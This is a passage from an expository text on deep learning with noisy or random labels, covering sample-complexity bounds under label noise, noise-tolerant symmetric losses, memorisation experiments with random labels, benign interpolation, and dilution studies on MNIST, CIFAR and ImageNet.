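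Under random classification noise, which flips each label with probability d, a rule whose true error is e disagrees with the recorded labels at a rate of d + e(1 − 2d). This is the two-class case of the formula for noisy error that Toner and Storkey use. The noise makes it harder to tell a perfect rule from one that is wrong on 5% of inputs. With clean labels, the two rules disagree with 0% and 5% of the labels. With 40% of labels flipped, they disagree with 40% and 41%, so the gap shrinks from 5 points to 1. Random variation in a sample is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample's size, so detecting a gap one fifth as large takes about 25 times as many examples. In general, the number of examples needed grows as 1/(1 − 2d)².

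Angluin and Laird's theorem makes this precise. If the learner chooses from H candidate rules, one of which is correct, then

(2/(ε²(1 − 2d)²)) × ln(2H/δ)

examples are enough for the rule that disagrees least with the labels to have an error below ε, except with probability δ. For 1,000 candidate rules and ε and δ both at 5%, that is about 8,500 examples when d is close to zero and about 212,000 when d is 40%. Laird later reduced the dependence on ε from 1/ε² to 1/ε. The learner does not even need to know the noise rate, because the best candidate's disagreement with a large sample is itself an estimate of d.

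Extra classes make noise much cheaper. Zhu and colleagues' error bound for any number of classes depends on how much the noise shrinks the true class's lead over its rivals, and the number of examples grows as one over the square of that shrinkage. For symmetric noise the shrinkage is the factor 1 − dK/(K − 1) from the first formula, which gives these multiples of the clean-label requirement:

| Labels wrong | Two classes | Ten classes |
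|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| 20% | 2.8 | 1.7 |
| 40% | 25 | 3.2 |
| 45% | 100 | 4 |
| 60% | cannot learn | 9 |
| 80% | cannot learn | 81 |

If someone could find and delete the mislabeled examples, 40% noise would require only 1.7 times as many examples, enough to replace the deleted ones. In the two-class case, the rest of the factor of 25 comes from not knowing which labels are wrong.

Malicious classification noise is no harder to learn from than random noise at the same rate. Whenever the adversary leaves a label alone, the true rule disagrees with one label fewer than it would under random flips, and a bad rule's disagreements fall by at most one. The same number of examples is therefore enough.

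An adversary who can replace the input as well as the label is far more dangerous. Diochnos presents a proof, which goes back to Kearns and Li, that no learner can guarantee an error below ε if the adversary corrupts examples at a rate of ε/(1 + ε) or more. For a target error of 10%, the limit is one example in eleven. Suppose there are only two inputs, a common one that makes up 90% of cases and a rare one that makes up 10%, and two candidate rules that disagree only on the rare one. At each opportunity, the adversary submits the rare input with the wrong label. Correctly labeled copies of the rare input also make up one example in eleven, because 10/11 of the data are uncorrupted and a tenth of those are rare. The rare input therefore arrives equally often with each label, and no amount of data can show which rule is right.

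These counts of data don't include computing time. Angluin and Laird proved that finding the rule that disagrees with the fewest training labels is NP-hard, even for rules as simple as "features 2 and 5 are both present". In practice, this makes the search infeasible for large problems.

### The majority voter and the copier

Two hypothetical learners show how much the effect of label noise depends on the way a learner uses the labels. Both look up the training photographs most similar to a new one. The majority voter takes the most common label among many neighbours, while the copier takes the label of the single nearest neighbour. In this example, there are ten classes, the labels have 40% symmetric noise, and all the neighbours truly belong to the same class as the new photograph.

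In a nearest-neighbour vote with only ten neighbours, there are on average six correct labels and four wrong ones scattered over nine classes, and the correct label wins outright about 97% of the time. Under pair noise, the wrong labels all fall in the same class, and the correct label wins outright only 63% of the time. Reaching 98% would then take about 100 neighbours. In both cases, more data improves the vote.

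When 40% of training labels are wrong, a classifier that copies the label of its nearest neighbour is right 60% of the time. Its error rate equals the noise rate, and more data does not help, because the new nearest neighbour is just as likely to have a wrong label.

Baygorrea and Gomes's networks fell between the copier and the voter, depending on when training stopped. On their noisy MNIST labels, a copier would score about 100% minus the noise rate. The networks' final accuracies were at most six points above that, while their peak accuracies were much closer to the voter's. The copier's and voter's accuracies are therefore useful reference lines for reading an accuracy curve, though the resemblance does not prove that the networks work by looking up neighbours.

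### Why concentrated errors do more harm

In *The Resistance to Label Noise in K-NN and CNN*, Drory, Avidan and colleagues (2018) tested whether real networks behave like the majority voter, known technically as the k-nearest-neighbour classifier, where k is the number of neighbours. They found that the probabilities a trained network assigns to a test image resemble the mix of labels among similar training images. For example, if a share γ of labels is redrawn at random from ten classes, the network gives the true class a probability of about 1 − γ + γ/10 and each other class about γ/10, matching the mix of labels in a typical neighbourhood.

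Drory and colleagues then derived a formula for the voter's accuracy, which adds up the probabilities of every split of k votes that puts the true class ahead. With k = 1 it describes the copier. The formula matched actual nearest-neighbour classifiers very well, and the curves for networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet had the same general shape. Accuracy dropped noticeably only as random noise approached 90% or pair noise approached 50%. The comparison with networks is a loose test, because each k gives a different curve and nothing determines in advance which k suits a network. The networks were also trained with early stopping, which keeps them from memorising wrong labels.

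The model also predicts that accuracy depends on where the errors are. Drory and colleagues imagine an annotator who marks every poodle as a cat. A new poodle's neighbours are mostly other poodles labelled "cat", so the vote is wrong. Correctly labelled neighbours can outvote scattered errors, but not errors that fill a whole neighbourhood. If the errors are fully concentrated, accuracy should be about 1 − γ, as low as the copier's.

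To create concentrated label errors, Drory and colleagues took the internal features of a network trained on clean labels, split each class into clusters of similar images, and gave every image in one cluster the same wrong label. With 20% of the MNIST labels wrong, a network trained on scattered errors reached nearly 100% accuracy, and one trained on concentrated errors reached about 80%. If the scattered errors all go to one partner class, the two datasets have the same transition matrix, so the matrix can't be used to predict whether a given amount of noise barely affects accuracy or reduces it by about 20 points.

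Concentrated noise violates the Massart noise condition because the flip rate inside the affected cluster is 100%. An attacker who chooses which labels to change can do damage with even fewer wrong labels. Diochnos describes a learner that sorts inputs into groups and gives each group its majority label. Flipping slightly more than half the labels in a group reverses the majority, so changing just over 5% of all labels can cause an error of 10%.

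### Losses that tolerate random flips

Networks do not minimise the number of disagreements directly. They minimise a loss, and some losses keep their ranking of networks when labels flip at random while others do not. A loss ℓ is symmetric if, for any output of the network, adding up the losses for all K possible labels gives the same constant C:

ℓ(f(x), 1) + ℓ(f(x), 2) + … + ℓ(f(x), K) = C

Suppose the loss on the true label is ℓ. The losses on the wrong labels then add up to C − ℓ, and each of those labels occurs with probability d/(K − 1). The average loss under symmetric noise is

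(1 − d)ℓ + (C − ℓ) × d/(K − 1) = ℓ(1 − dK/(K − 1)) + Cd/(K − 1)

With a symmetric loss and K possible labels, the network with the lowest loss on clean labels also has the lowest average loss on noisy ones, as long as the noise rate is below (K − 1)/K. *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks* (2026) credits this result to Ghosh and colleagues, who published it in 2015 and 2017. Counting errors is a symmetric loss, since every prediction is wrong for K − 1 of the K labels.

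The mean absolute error is another symmetric loss. It adds up the absolute differences between the network's probabilities and the ideal output, which is 1 for the recorded label and 0 for every other class. The result is 2(1 − p), where p is now the probability that the network gives to the recorded label. Summed over ten possible labels, this loss is always 18.

Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, is −ln p, where p is the probability the network gives to the label. Its sum over all possible labels depends on the network's output. With ten classes, the sum is 23.0 if the network gives each class a probability of 0.1, and 61.2 if it gives one class 0.99 and splits the rest equally. Under label noise, part of this sum enters the average loss, so the loss penalizes confident networks even when they are right.

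The penalty can reverse the ranking of two networks. For example, a hypothetical confident network with ten classes gives the true class a probability of 0.99 on every photograph. A hesitant network with the same classes gives its chosen class a probability of 0.6, and chooses the wrong class for 5% of photographs. Both split the remaining probability equally among the other nine classes.

| Average loss | Confident network, 100% accurate | Hesitant network, 95% accurate |
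|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, clean labels | 0.01 | 0.64 |
| Cross-entropy, 40% flipped | 2.73 | 1.62 |
| Mean absolute error, clean labels | 0.02 | 0.86 |
| Mean absolute error, 40% flipped | 0.81 | 1.28 |

With flipped labels, the less accurate network has the lower cross-entropy, while the mean absolute error still ranks the two correctly. Cross-entropy is still useful, because a network that always picks the right class with low confidence would have a lower loss than either, at 1.55. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, cross-entropy is lowest when the outputs equal the label probabilities q, and under symmetric noise the right class has the largest q. Cross-entropy's tendency to favor a less accurate network matters when the network or the data are limited.

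Cross-entropy has no upper limit. A label to which the network gives a probability of 0.001 adds a loss of 6.9, and the loss keeps growing as the probability falls, so a few wrong labels can have a large effect on the weights. The mean absolute error, by contrast, never exceeds 2. *rSDNet* (Jana and Ghosh, 2026) attributes the problem to the fact that minimising cross-entropy is the same as maximum-likelihood estimation, which has long been known to be sensitive to contaminated data. It proposes a family of losses that give less weight to examples whose labels the network gives a low probability.

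The mean absolute error has not replaced cross-entropy because it can make learning very slow early in training. The last layer of a network produces a score for each class and converts the scores to probabilities. If the recorded label has probability p, raising its score lowers cross-entropy at a rate of 1 − p but lowers the mean absolute error at a rate of only 2p(1 − p). At p = 0.05 the rates are 0.95 and 0.095. With the mean absolute error, examples whose recorded label has a low probability therefore have little effect on training. This limits the harm from wrong labels, but early in training nearly every example is like this, and with 1,000 classes the network would hardly start learning.

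*Joint Asymmetric Loss for Learning with Noisy Labels* (2025) describes several losses that mix the two, such as generalized cross-entropy, which make training easier but give up some tolerance to noise. Other researchers relax the symmetry condition. *Robust Losses from Univariate Base Functions for Noisy-Label Learning* (2026) describes a broader class of asymmetric losses that also tolerate noise as long as clean labels dominate. *Variation-Bounded Loss for Noise-Tolerant Learning* (2025) uses a ratio to measure how far a loss is from symmetric, with 1 meaning symmetric, and proves that a smaller ratio gives a tighter limit on the extra error.

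### The best rule and the trained network

These theorems describe the best rule given enough data, but training by small weight updates may find a different one. For deep networks, Angluin and Laird's bound on the number of examples is also very large, because it grows with the logarithm of the number of candidate rules. Baygorrea and Gomes's small network had about 670,000 weights. At 32 bits per weight, it can represent up to 2 to the power of 21 million rules. For a two-class task and the same 5% targets as before, the bound is about 12 billion examples with clean labels and 300 billion with 40% of labels flipped, while MNIST has 60,000.

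When a network can represent very many rules, the rule that disagrees least with the training labels is no longer the true one. If 40% of the labels are flipped, the true rule disagrees with 40% of the training labels, while a network that memorises them all disagrees with none. Deep networks can memorise labels in this way, since those trained by Zhang, Bengio and colleagues fitted even random labels.

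Priebe and colleagues prove that a learner reaches the lowest possible error under symmetric noise below (K − 1)/K, where K is the number of classes, if its estimates of the label probabilities become exact as the data grow. Earlier proofs show that some deep networks, including networks with more weights than examples, meet this condition when the starting weights, step size and number of updates are suitable. The theorem holds only in the limit of unlimited data. When Priebe and colleagues trained ordinary image networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 without enforcing the condition, accuracy still fell very slowly until the noise was close to the threshold.

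Zhu and colleagues saw a less favourable result when they trained a ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer image network, from start to finish on CIFAR images with flipped labels. Its accuracy declined steadily as the noise increased. They then trained only a linear classifier, with no protection against noise, on features from networks that had learned without the noisy labels. This classifier's accuracy barely changed as the noise increased. It had too few adjustable weights to memorise the wrong labels, so it behaved much more like the majority voter.

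Having few weights does not by itself protect a classifier from wrong labels. *Classification with imperfect training labels* (Cannings, Fan and Samworth, 2018) compared three older methods under noise that may depend on both the input and the true class. Under certain conditions, nearest-neighbour classifiers and support vector machines approached the lowest possible error as fast as with clean labels, and wrong labels sometimes helped. Linear discriminant analysis, which separates the classes with a straight line calculated from their averages and spread, usually failed to reach the lowest error however much data it had, unless the classes were equally common.

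## Training on completely random labels or pixels

In 2016, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues found that standard image networks can fit any labels, and much of the later work on memorisation starts from their experiment. They trained a network on a real dataset, then trained the same network with the same settings on a copy with random labels. *Understanding Deep Learning (Still) Requires Rethinking Generalization*, the updated version published in 2021, gives the example of a dog picture relabelled "airplane". A network can memorise such labels, but it cannot learn a rule from them that works on new photographs, because the labels are unrelated to the images. Learning theory gives no useful guarantee of accuracy on new data for a network that can fit any labels.

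They called this a randomisation test, after a similar check in statistics, and used six versions of the data:

- True labels: the original dataset.
- Partly corrupted labels: with probability p, an image gets a label drawn at random from all the classes.
- Random labels: every image gets a random label.
- Shuffled pixels: one random reordering of the pixels applies to every training and test image.
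- Random pixels: each image gets its own random reordering.
- Gaussian images: random numbers with the same mean and variance as the real images replace every pixel.

Applying the same pixel shuffle to every photograph preserves all the information in the photographs. But it moves neighbouring pixels far apart, which makes the pictures harder for a convolutional network, whose layers detect patterns in small patches.

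Zhang and colleagues expected training on random labels to fail or at least slow down substantially. On CIFAR-10, four quite different networks fitted them almost perfectly. Two were convolutional: small versions of Inception, a Google design, and of AlexNet, which won the 2012 ImageNet contest. The other two were fully connected, meaning that each unit takes input from every unit in the layer before it. None of the runs in this table used random cropping or any other protection against overfitting:

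| Network | Weights (millions) | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1.65 | 100% | 9.78% | 85.75% |
| Small AlexNet | 1.39 | 99.82% | 9.86% | 76.07% |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | 1.74 | 100% | 10.48% | 52.39% |
| Fully connected, one hidden layer | 1.21 | 99.34% | 10.61% | 50.51% |

With random cropping, the small Inception network reached 89% accuracy on true labels. The four networks memorised random labels about equally well, but their accuracy with true labels ranged from 51% to 86%, so a network's ability to memorise is a poor predictor of its accuracy on real data.

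A full-size Inception network trained on ImageNet with labels drawn at random from 1,000 classes fitted 95.2% of them, or about 1.2 million. Its test accuracy was 0.11%, compared with 0.1% for guessing. The same network reached 59.8% test accuracy when trained on the true labels with the same settings.

Random labels lengthened training only by a small constant factor. The loss took a while to start falling, then fell quickly. It started falling sooner with random pixels and Gaussian images than with random labels on real photographs. Zhang and colleagues suggest that noise images differ from one another more than two photographs of dogs do, which makes it easier for the network to learn a different label for each.

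In the experiment with partly corrupted labels, each label was replaced with a random class with probability p. The random class could be the true one, so p = 0.5 made 45% of the labels wrong. The small Inception network fitted the whole CIFAR-10 training set at every value of p, though it took longer as p rose. Test error rose steadily with p and reached 90%, the error rate of guessing, at p = 1. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the network learns whatever signal remains in the labels and memorises the rest by brute force. Training error was zero whether the network classified 86% or 10% of new images correctly, so it can't be used to detect the loss of accuracy.

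### Why capacity does not explain generalisation

A classifier generalises if it does about as well on new examples as on its training examples. Learning theory traditionally explains generalisation by limits on capacity, which is roughly how many different labellings a family of classifiers can produce. One measure of capacity, the VC dimension, is the size of the largest set of inputs that the family can label in every possible way. The VC dimension of straight lines in a plane is three, because lines can split some sets of three points in every possible way, but no set of four.

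Another measure, Rademacher complexity, is how well the best classifier in the family can match coin-flip labels on a given set of inputs, on average. It is 0 if the best match is no better than chance and 1 if the family can match any labels perfectly. Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026), in *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, cite the standard bound for two classes. With m training examples, and except with probability δ,

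true error ≤ training error + Rademacher complexity + 3√(ln(2/δ)/(2m))

With 50,000 examples and δ = 5%, the last term is about 0.018. If a family with a Rademacher complexity of 0.1 contains a classifier that fits the training data perfectly, that classifier is wrong on at most about 12% of new examples. A family that can match any random labels has a complexity of 1, which raises the bound to 102%. That is uninformative because an error rate can't exceed 100%. Zhang and colleagues tested ten classes but expected the same result for two. The VC dimension doesn't give a useful guarantee either, because a network that can fit any labels on 50,000 images has a VC dimension of at least 50,000, which is too large for that many images.

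Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer network can fit any labels on n images of d numbers each with only 2n + d weights. The first d weights turn each image into a different number, which orders the images along a line. Each of the network's n units has a threshold just below one image's number. A unit outputs zero below its threshold, and its output rises in a straight line above it. The first image activates only the first unit, so the first output weight can be set to give that image its label. The second image activates the first two units, so the second output weight can be set to correct any error left by the first, and so on along the line. For CIFAR-10 images cropped to 28 × 28 pixels, as in the experiments, this takes 102,352 weights, while the small Inception network has 16 times as many. The proof shows only that suitable weights exist, but in the experiments ordinary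 training found weights that fit random labels.

*Understanding Deep Learning (Still) Requires Rethinking Generalization* uses the term effective capacity for the set of classifiers that training can actually reach, which might be a small part of what a network could represent. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, treat the random-label result as evidence against the idea that this set is simple, because a network limited to a simple set would have made many training errors on random labels, and the trained network made almost none.

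The experiments also rule out two explanations that do not rely on the size of the model family. One is uniform stability, which holds that a learning method generalises if replacing any single training example barely changes the result. Uniform stability is defined over every possible labelling, so it has the same value for true and random labels. It therefore cannot explain why the network trained on true labels is 86% accurate on test data and the one trained on random labels is only 10% accurate.

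The other explanation is regularisation, meaning techniques that discourage overfitting, such as weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and dropout (switching off random units during training). With both turned on, the ImageNet network still fitted 91% of the random labels, although the small AlexNet failed to fit random CIFAR-10 labels with weight decay. With true labels, removing regularisation lowered ImageNet test accuracy from 78% to 60%, which is still 600 times better than guessing.

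### Benign interpolation

A classifier that fits every training example interpolates the data, and the interpolation is benign if the classifier is still accurate on new examples. Sterkenburg and colleagues point out that benign interpolation doesn't contradict the classical theorems. Under those theorems, only a family of classifiers with limited capacity can have a guarantee that holds for every possible kind of data. A family without that guarantee may still do well on photographs.

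Belkin and colleagues found that test error can fall twice as a model grows, a pattern known as double descent. It falls at first, then rises as the model approaches the size at which it can just fit all the training data, and then falls again beyond that size, sometimes below its earlier minimum. Later critics argued that some of these second descents disappear with a better measure of capacity, but their analysis did not cover deep networks.

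Many classifiers can fit the same training data perfectly, so a perfectly fitted network's accuracy on new data depends on which one training finds. Zhang and colleagues showed that for linear models, training by small updates from zero weights finds the perfect fit with the smallest norm (the square root of the sum of the squared weights). On MNIST, a classifier of this kind fitted the training labels exactly and misclassified only 1.2% of the test digits. Processing the images with a standard filter first raised the norm from about 220 to 390 but halved the test error to 0.6%, so a small norm cannot fully explain the accuracy.

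Another account, which Sterkenburg and colleagues attribute to Bartlett and colleagues, is more relevant to wrong labels. It describes the interpolating classifier as the sum of a simple, smooth part that makes the predictions and a spiky part that fits the leftover noise. If the spike around a mislabelled dog photograph is narrow, very few new photographs fall inside it, so the wrong label does little harm. The copier has no narrow spikes, because each mislabelled image decides the answer for every new image that is closer to it than to any other training image.

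Sterkenburg and colleagues think that these accounts are incomplete. Theorems connect low capacity to generalisation, but capacity is a property of a whole family of classifiers. The newer accounts call an individual classifier simple because it is smooth, has small weights or has a short description, and Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no comparable theorem for any of these properties. What counts as a short description also depends on the language used. Simple classifiers might generalise because the world is simple, though they find this hard to believe as a general claim. Another possible explanation is that the way people collect and organise datasets tends to leave simple patterns in them. *Why Don't Today's Deep Nets Overfit to Their Training Data?*, a commentary that accompanied the 2021 version of Zhang and colleagues' paper, also found no conclusive explanation, and noted that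 the proposed measures of a trained network's complexity correlate only weakly with generalisation.

The classical bounds inevitably fail for networks that fit noisy training labels perfectly. If 20% of the labels are wrong at random, such a network's error on new labels with the same noise is at least 20 points higher than its training error, however much data there is. This would be true even if the network's accuracy on clean data were perfect. But when Zhang and colleagues corrupted part of the labels, their network also got worse on clean test images as the noise increased.

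### What networks learn from random labels

Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2020), in *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?*, tested whether a network learns anything useful from real photographs with random labels, which teach it nothing about the classes. They trained VGG16, a 16-layer convolutional network, on 20,000 CIFAR-10 images with random labels, then on 25,000 other images with either true labels or new random ones. In one setting, the pre-trained network learned both kinds of labels faster than a network that started from scratch. With larger starting weights and 50 random classes in the first phase instead of 5, it learned more slowly. Across roughly 3,000 further runs on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, pre-training on random labels very often sped up later training and rarely slowed it down. The benefit was mostly speed, and in their two main examples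 the final test accuracy with true labels was lower than without pre-training.

Part of the speed-up is trivial, because training makes the weights larger, which changes how strongly later updates affect the network. Maennel and colleagues therefore scaled the weights of the VGG16 networks back to their original size before the second phase, and the benefit remained. Most of the rest came from the first layers. Small patches of photographs vary much more in some ways than in others. For example, they differ a lot in overall brightness but rarely contain fine checkerboard patterns. Maennel and colleagues proved that, for normally distributed inputs, training on random labels makes the first layer's weights vary along the same directions as the patches, and they found the same alignment on CIFAR-10.

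To test whether this alignment caused the speed-up, they replaced the trained weights with new random ones that had the same pattern of variation. In a small network, this recovered almost the whole benefit. They also computed starting weights for three layers directly from the images, without training on random labels. After 100 updates with true labels, a network with these weights had a test accuracy of 40%, compared with 31% for ordinary starting weights. After 1,000 updates, the accuracies were 56% and 53%.

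In the other setting, the later layers caused the harm. During pre-training, many of their units became so specialised that they responded to few new images, and some stopped responding permanently when the task changed. Wider networks had enough spare units to avoid the problem. *Less Data, Faster Training* (2026) reports a similar speed-up when a network trains first on a small set of random labels and then on a large set of true ones.

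The later layers also look worse by other measures. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) repeated the randomisation test on three types of network and found that the weights of the inner layers have a much higher rank with random labels than with true ones, meaning they use more independent directions. *The Effect of Label Noise on the Information Content of Neural Representations* (2025) found that the features a network learns from fully random labels can be less informative than those of a network with random weights.

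Data augmentation, which shows the network a slightly altered copy of each image at every pass, changes this result. Anagnostidis, Bachmann and colleagues (2022), in *The Curious Case of Benign Memorization*, trained a ResNet-18, an 18-layer network, on CIFAR-10 with random labels and used cropping, flipping, colour changes and blends of two images. They then removed the last layers and used the remaining ones to turn every image into a list of features. To score the features, they classified each test image by a vote among the 20 training images with the most similar features, now with their correct labels:

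| How the network was trained | Accuracy of the vote |
|---|---|
| No training | 40.6% |
| Random labels | 12.4% |
| Random labels and augmentation | 76.2% |
| True labels | 83.6% |
| True labels and augmentation | 91.3% |

The 76.2% measures how well the features group similar images together. It does not mean that the network learned the classes from random labels, since the vote uses 50,000 correct ones. The network's own predictions on new images were still no better than guessing, because it had memorised the random labels, almost entirely in its last layers.

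Anagnostidis and colleagues attribute this to the network's limited capacity. Constantly changing copies produce too many distinct images to memorise one by one, so the network can fit the labels only by learning to treat copies of the same image alike. The features it learns this way are also useful for classification. To test this explanation, the researchers gave each altered copy its own random label. With enough copies, the network could no longer fit all the labels. When all copies of an image shared a label, the features improved as the number of copies grew.

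Another test grouped each of 1,000 images with 49 different images from the same true class and gave the whole group the same random label. The vote was 12.4% accurate, compared with 54.7% with altered copies of the 1,000 images. The benefit therefore depends on the copies being versions of the same picture. It is also slow to appear, since neither the training loss nor the features improved for about 3,000 epochs.

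### Networks that memorise the same labels differently

Two networks can memorise the same random labels and still predict different classes for a new image. Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, trained 20 convolutional networks on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images with the same random labels, varying only the starting weights. By the end of training, the networks agreed almost perfectly on the training images, but on test images they had become more confident and disagreed more with one another. Across starting weights, a network was equally likely to assign a given test image to any of the ten classes. Networks trained on true labels disagreed much less on the test images.

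If all 20 networks had copied the label of the most similar training image and measured similarity in the same way, they would have agreed on new images too. They could still have copied labels but each measured similarity differently. The networks trained on random labels agreed slightly more than 20 independent guessers would have, while those trained on random pixels behaved almost exactly like independent guessers.

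Attri and Guth also measured how long memorisation takes. They trained the same kind of network on between 3,125 and 50,000 images and recorded the epoch at which it first got 95% of the training labels right. The number of passes, t, followed a simple formula for n images:

t = a + b/n

For random labels, a was 34.7 and b was between 72,000 and 78,000. With b = 75,000, the formula gives about 36 passes (34.7 + 1.5) for 50,000 images and about 59 (34.7 + 24) for 3,125 images. A network therefore memorises a larger set of images in fewer passes, even though the images' labels are unrelated to one another.

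Attri and Guth did not identify the cause. One way to read the formula is to multiply it by n, which gives the total number of images shown as an + b, or about 35 showings per image plus a fixed 75,000. At their batch size of 108, the fixed 75,000 showings take about 700 weight updates. This fixed number was nearly the same for true labels, random labels and random pixels, so it may reflect a start-up phase that has little to do with memorisation. The number of showings per image, a, did differ. It was 10.3 for true labels and 29.4 for random pixels. Attri and Guth describe the formula only as a summary of their measurements, which come from one run per setting, and some of the runs with random pixels were unstable.

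Networks must also be larger to memorise larger training sets. For random labels, the minimum width needed grew roughly as the number of images to the power 0.4, so doubling the dataset required a network about 1.3 times as wide. For random pixels, the required width grew faster.

### Measuring memorisation during ordinary training

A network that memorises random labels when it has nothing else to learn might memorise much less when the labels are correct. Becker and colleagues measured this by giving every training image a second, random label. They trained an extra output layer, the random label prediction head, alongside the usual one to predict these labels from the network's internal features. The rest of the network learned only from the correct labels, so the extra layer did not affect it.

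With a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, the extra layer got about 70% of the random ImageNet labels right, although there were 100,000 possible labels and guessing would almost never succeed. An extra layer trained on the features of an untrained network failed, which means that normal training had made the features of individual images distinguishable. Extra layers attached after the first of the network's 12 blocks got almost nothing right, and accuracy rose with depth. The exact percentage depends on the extra layer's design, since having more possible random labels gives it more weights to memorise with.

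Becker and colleagues then added a penalty that trained the rest of the network to make the random labels unpredictable. On ImageNet, the penalty raised test accuracy by 1.5 points to 68.5%. On CIFAR-100, which has only 500 images per class, it reduced test accuracy. On subsets of ImageNet, it helped only when the subset contained a large share of the data. They argue that a small dataset contains many unusual but correct examples, and that a network that cannot memorise them relies on accidental patterns shared by the few images it has. When they added wrong labels to ImageNet, the penalty improved accuracy substantially, as expected, because memorising a wrong label never helps.

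### Why random labels do not measure the cost of partial noise

When every label is random, any learner scores about 10% on ten classes. This includes the majority voter and the copier, whose accuracies differ greatly under partial noise. Training on fully random labels therefore cannot show whether a learner tolerates ordinary label noise. Both Maennel et al. and Anagnostidis et al. treat partial noise as a separate problem.

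Experiments with random labels also show what a network does when there is no pattern to find. When only some labels are wrong, a pattern remains, and networks tend to learn it before they memorise the errors. Zhang and colleagues' curve for partly corrupted labels measures how much partial noise reduces accuracy, but only after the network has fitted every training label. Baygorrea and Gomes's networks were far less accurate at the end of training than at their peak, so such a curve can greatly exaggerate the loss of accuracy for anyone who stops training earlier.

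## Flipping a known share of the labels

Two experiments on MNIST seem to contradict each other. Baygorrea and Gomes flipped 40% of the labels, trained a small network for 200 epochs and ended at 65.9% accuracy. Rolnick and colleagues added 100 randomly labelled digits for every correctly labelled one, so 89% of the labels were wrong, and their best network was 91% accurate. On CIFAR-100, Song and colleagues trained a wide 16-layer network with 40% symmetric noise and combined several common protections against overfitting, including dropout and weight decay. Its test accuracy still stayed well below that of the same network trained on clean labels.

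Much of the disagreement disappears when one compares networks that had similar numbers of correct labels and stopped training at a similar stage.

### Adding random labels to a clean dataset

Rolnick and colleagues kept the whole clean dataset and raised the dilution ratio α, the number of randomly labelled examples per clean one. At the highest ratio they tried on each dataset, the results on clean test images were:

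| Dataset | α | Labels correct | Network | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100 | 11% | Convolutional, 4 layers | 91% |
| MNIST | 100 | 11% | Perceptron (no hidden layers) | 40% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 18% | ResNet, 101 layers | 85% |
| ImageNet | 5 | 17% | ResNet, 18 layers | 70% (top-5) |

Top-5 accuracy counts an answer as right if the correct class is among the five classes the network rates most probable, so the ImageNet figure is not comparable with the others. Random guessing would score 0.5%.

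Larger networks lost less accuracy as more labels were flipped. On MNIST, the accuracy of fully connected networks with one, two or four hidden layers fell more slowly than the perceptron's and faster than the convolutional network's. On CIFAR-10, the 101-layer ResNet's accuracy fell more slowly than that of convolutional networks with four and six layers.

In a separate MNIST experiment, Rolnick and colleagues fixed α at 20 and distributed the wrong labels unevenly. With even noise at this ratio, 14.3% of a digit's labels name the right class and 9.5% name each wrong one. They raised the share of one wrong class step by step until it was as common as the right one. Accuracy stayed close to its level under even noise until the two shares were almost equal. The favoured wrong class was either one that networks often confuse with the right one, one that they rarely confuse with it, or a random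 one. This choice made little difference, though random classes did slightly more harm. The results fit the rule that class-conditional noise does little damage while the correct label remains the most common. Because the errors depended only on the class, the experiment did not include the arrangement that Drory and colleagues found so harmful, in which a group of similar digits shares a wrong label.

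Wrong labels reduced accuracy less when the images were unrelated to the dataset. When Rolnick and colleagues added CIFAR-100 images with random CIFAR-10 labels to CIFAR-10, a six-layer network lost about half as much accuracy as it did with mislabelled CIFAR-10 images. Images of random pixels did not reduce its accuracy at any ratio.

The convolutional network needed 2,000 clean digits at α = 10 and 10,000 at α = 50 to reach 90% accuracy on MNIST. Accuracy was poor below the required number, and extra data helped little once the network had well over that number. The requirement grew slightly faster than the ratio of noisy to clean labels.

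Zhu and colleagues' error bound predicts nearly the same growth in the total number of examples. Dilution shrinks the true class's lead over the other classes by a factor of 1 + α, which is 11 at the lower ratio and 51 at the higher one. The total should grow as the square of that factor, so by about 21 times. The measured total grew 23 times, from 22,000 to 510,000 examples.

### Why random labels roughly cancel out

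Rolnick and colleagues attribute the robustness to the way a network averages its updates over a batch. Suppose an untrained network sees a photograph of a dog and gives each of ten classes a probability of 0.1. With cross-entropy, the label "dog" pushes the network's score for "dog" up at a rate of 0.9, and any other label pushes it down at a rate of 0.1. A random label is "dog" one time in ten, so its average push is 0.1 × 0.9 − 0.9 × 0.1 = 0. A correct label always pushes the score up by 0.9. With ten random labels for every correct one, the average push is 0.9/11, or about 0.08, which is much weaker than with clean labels but in the same direction.

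A real batch only approximates this average. A batch of 128 images contains about 13 dogs, and the average push on the "dog" score has a standard deviation of about 0.11, larger than the signal of 0.08. The standard deviation is about 0.22 in a batch of 32, which has about three dogs, and about 0.08 in a batch of 256. Larger batches should therefore tolerate more noise, as Rolnick and colleagues found when they trained a two-layer convolutional network on MNIST with batch sizes from 32 to 256.

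They also calculated the loss for an infinitely large batch, in which the random labels occur in exactly their expected proportions. With K classes, and with p(k) as the probability that the network gives to class k, this noisy loss function is the average over images of

−(1/(1 + α)) × ln p(true class) − (α/(K(1 + α))) × [ln p(1) + … + ln p(K)]

The term with the true class is the ordinary cross-entropy divided by 1 + α. The term that sums over all the classes comes from the random labels and is smallest when the network gives every class the same probability. Their sum is smallest when the outputs match the label probabilities. For ten classes and α = 10, those are 18% for the true class and 9% for each of the others, so the network still predicts the right class, but with low confidence.

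To test this, they trained the two-layer network on clean MNIST labels with the noisy loss function, which simulates any amount of dilution without the randomness of small batches. Its accuracy did not fall as α increased. This suggests that the damage in their diluted datasets came mainly from random variation between batches. They describe noise as reducing the effective batch size, and recommend larger batches. They also recommend lower learning rates, because small batches need small steps.

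The effects of random labels cancel only for features that images share. A wrong label also trains the network to associate the wrong class with details specific to one photograph, and no other image counteracts this. Rolnick and colleagues repeated images with conflicting labels, so these effects cancelled too. When an image has a single fixed label, the network can memorise it.

### How far the robustness depends on the design

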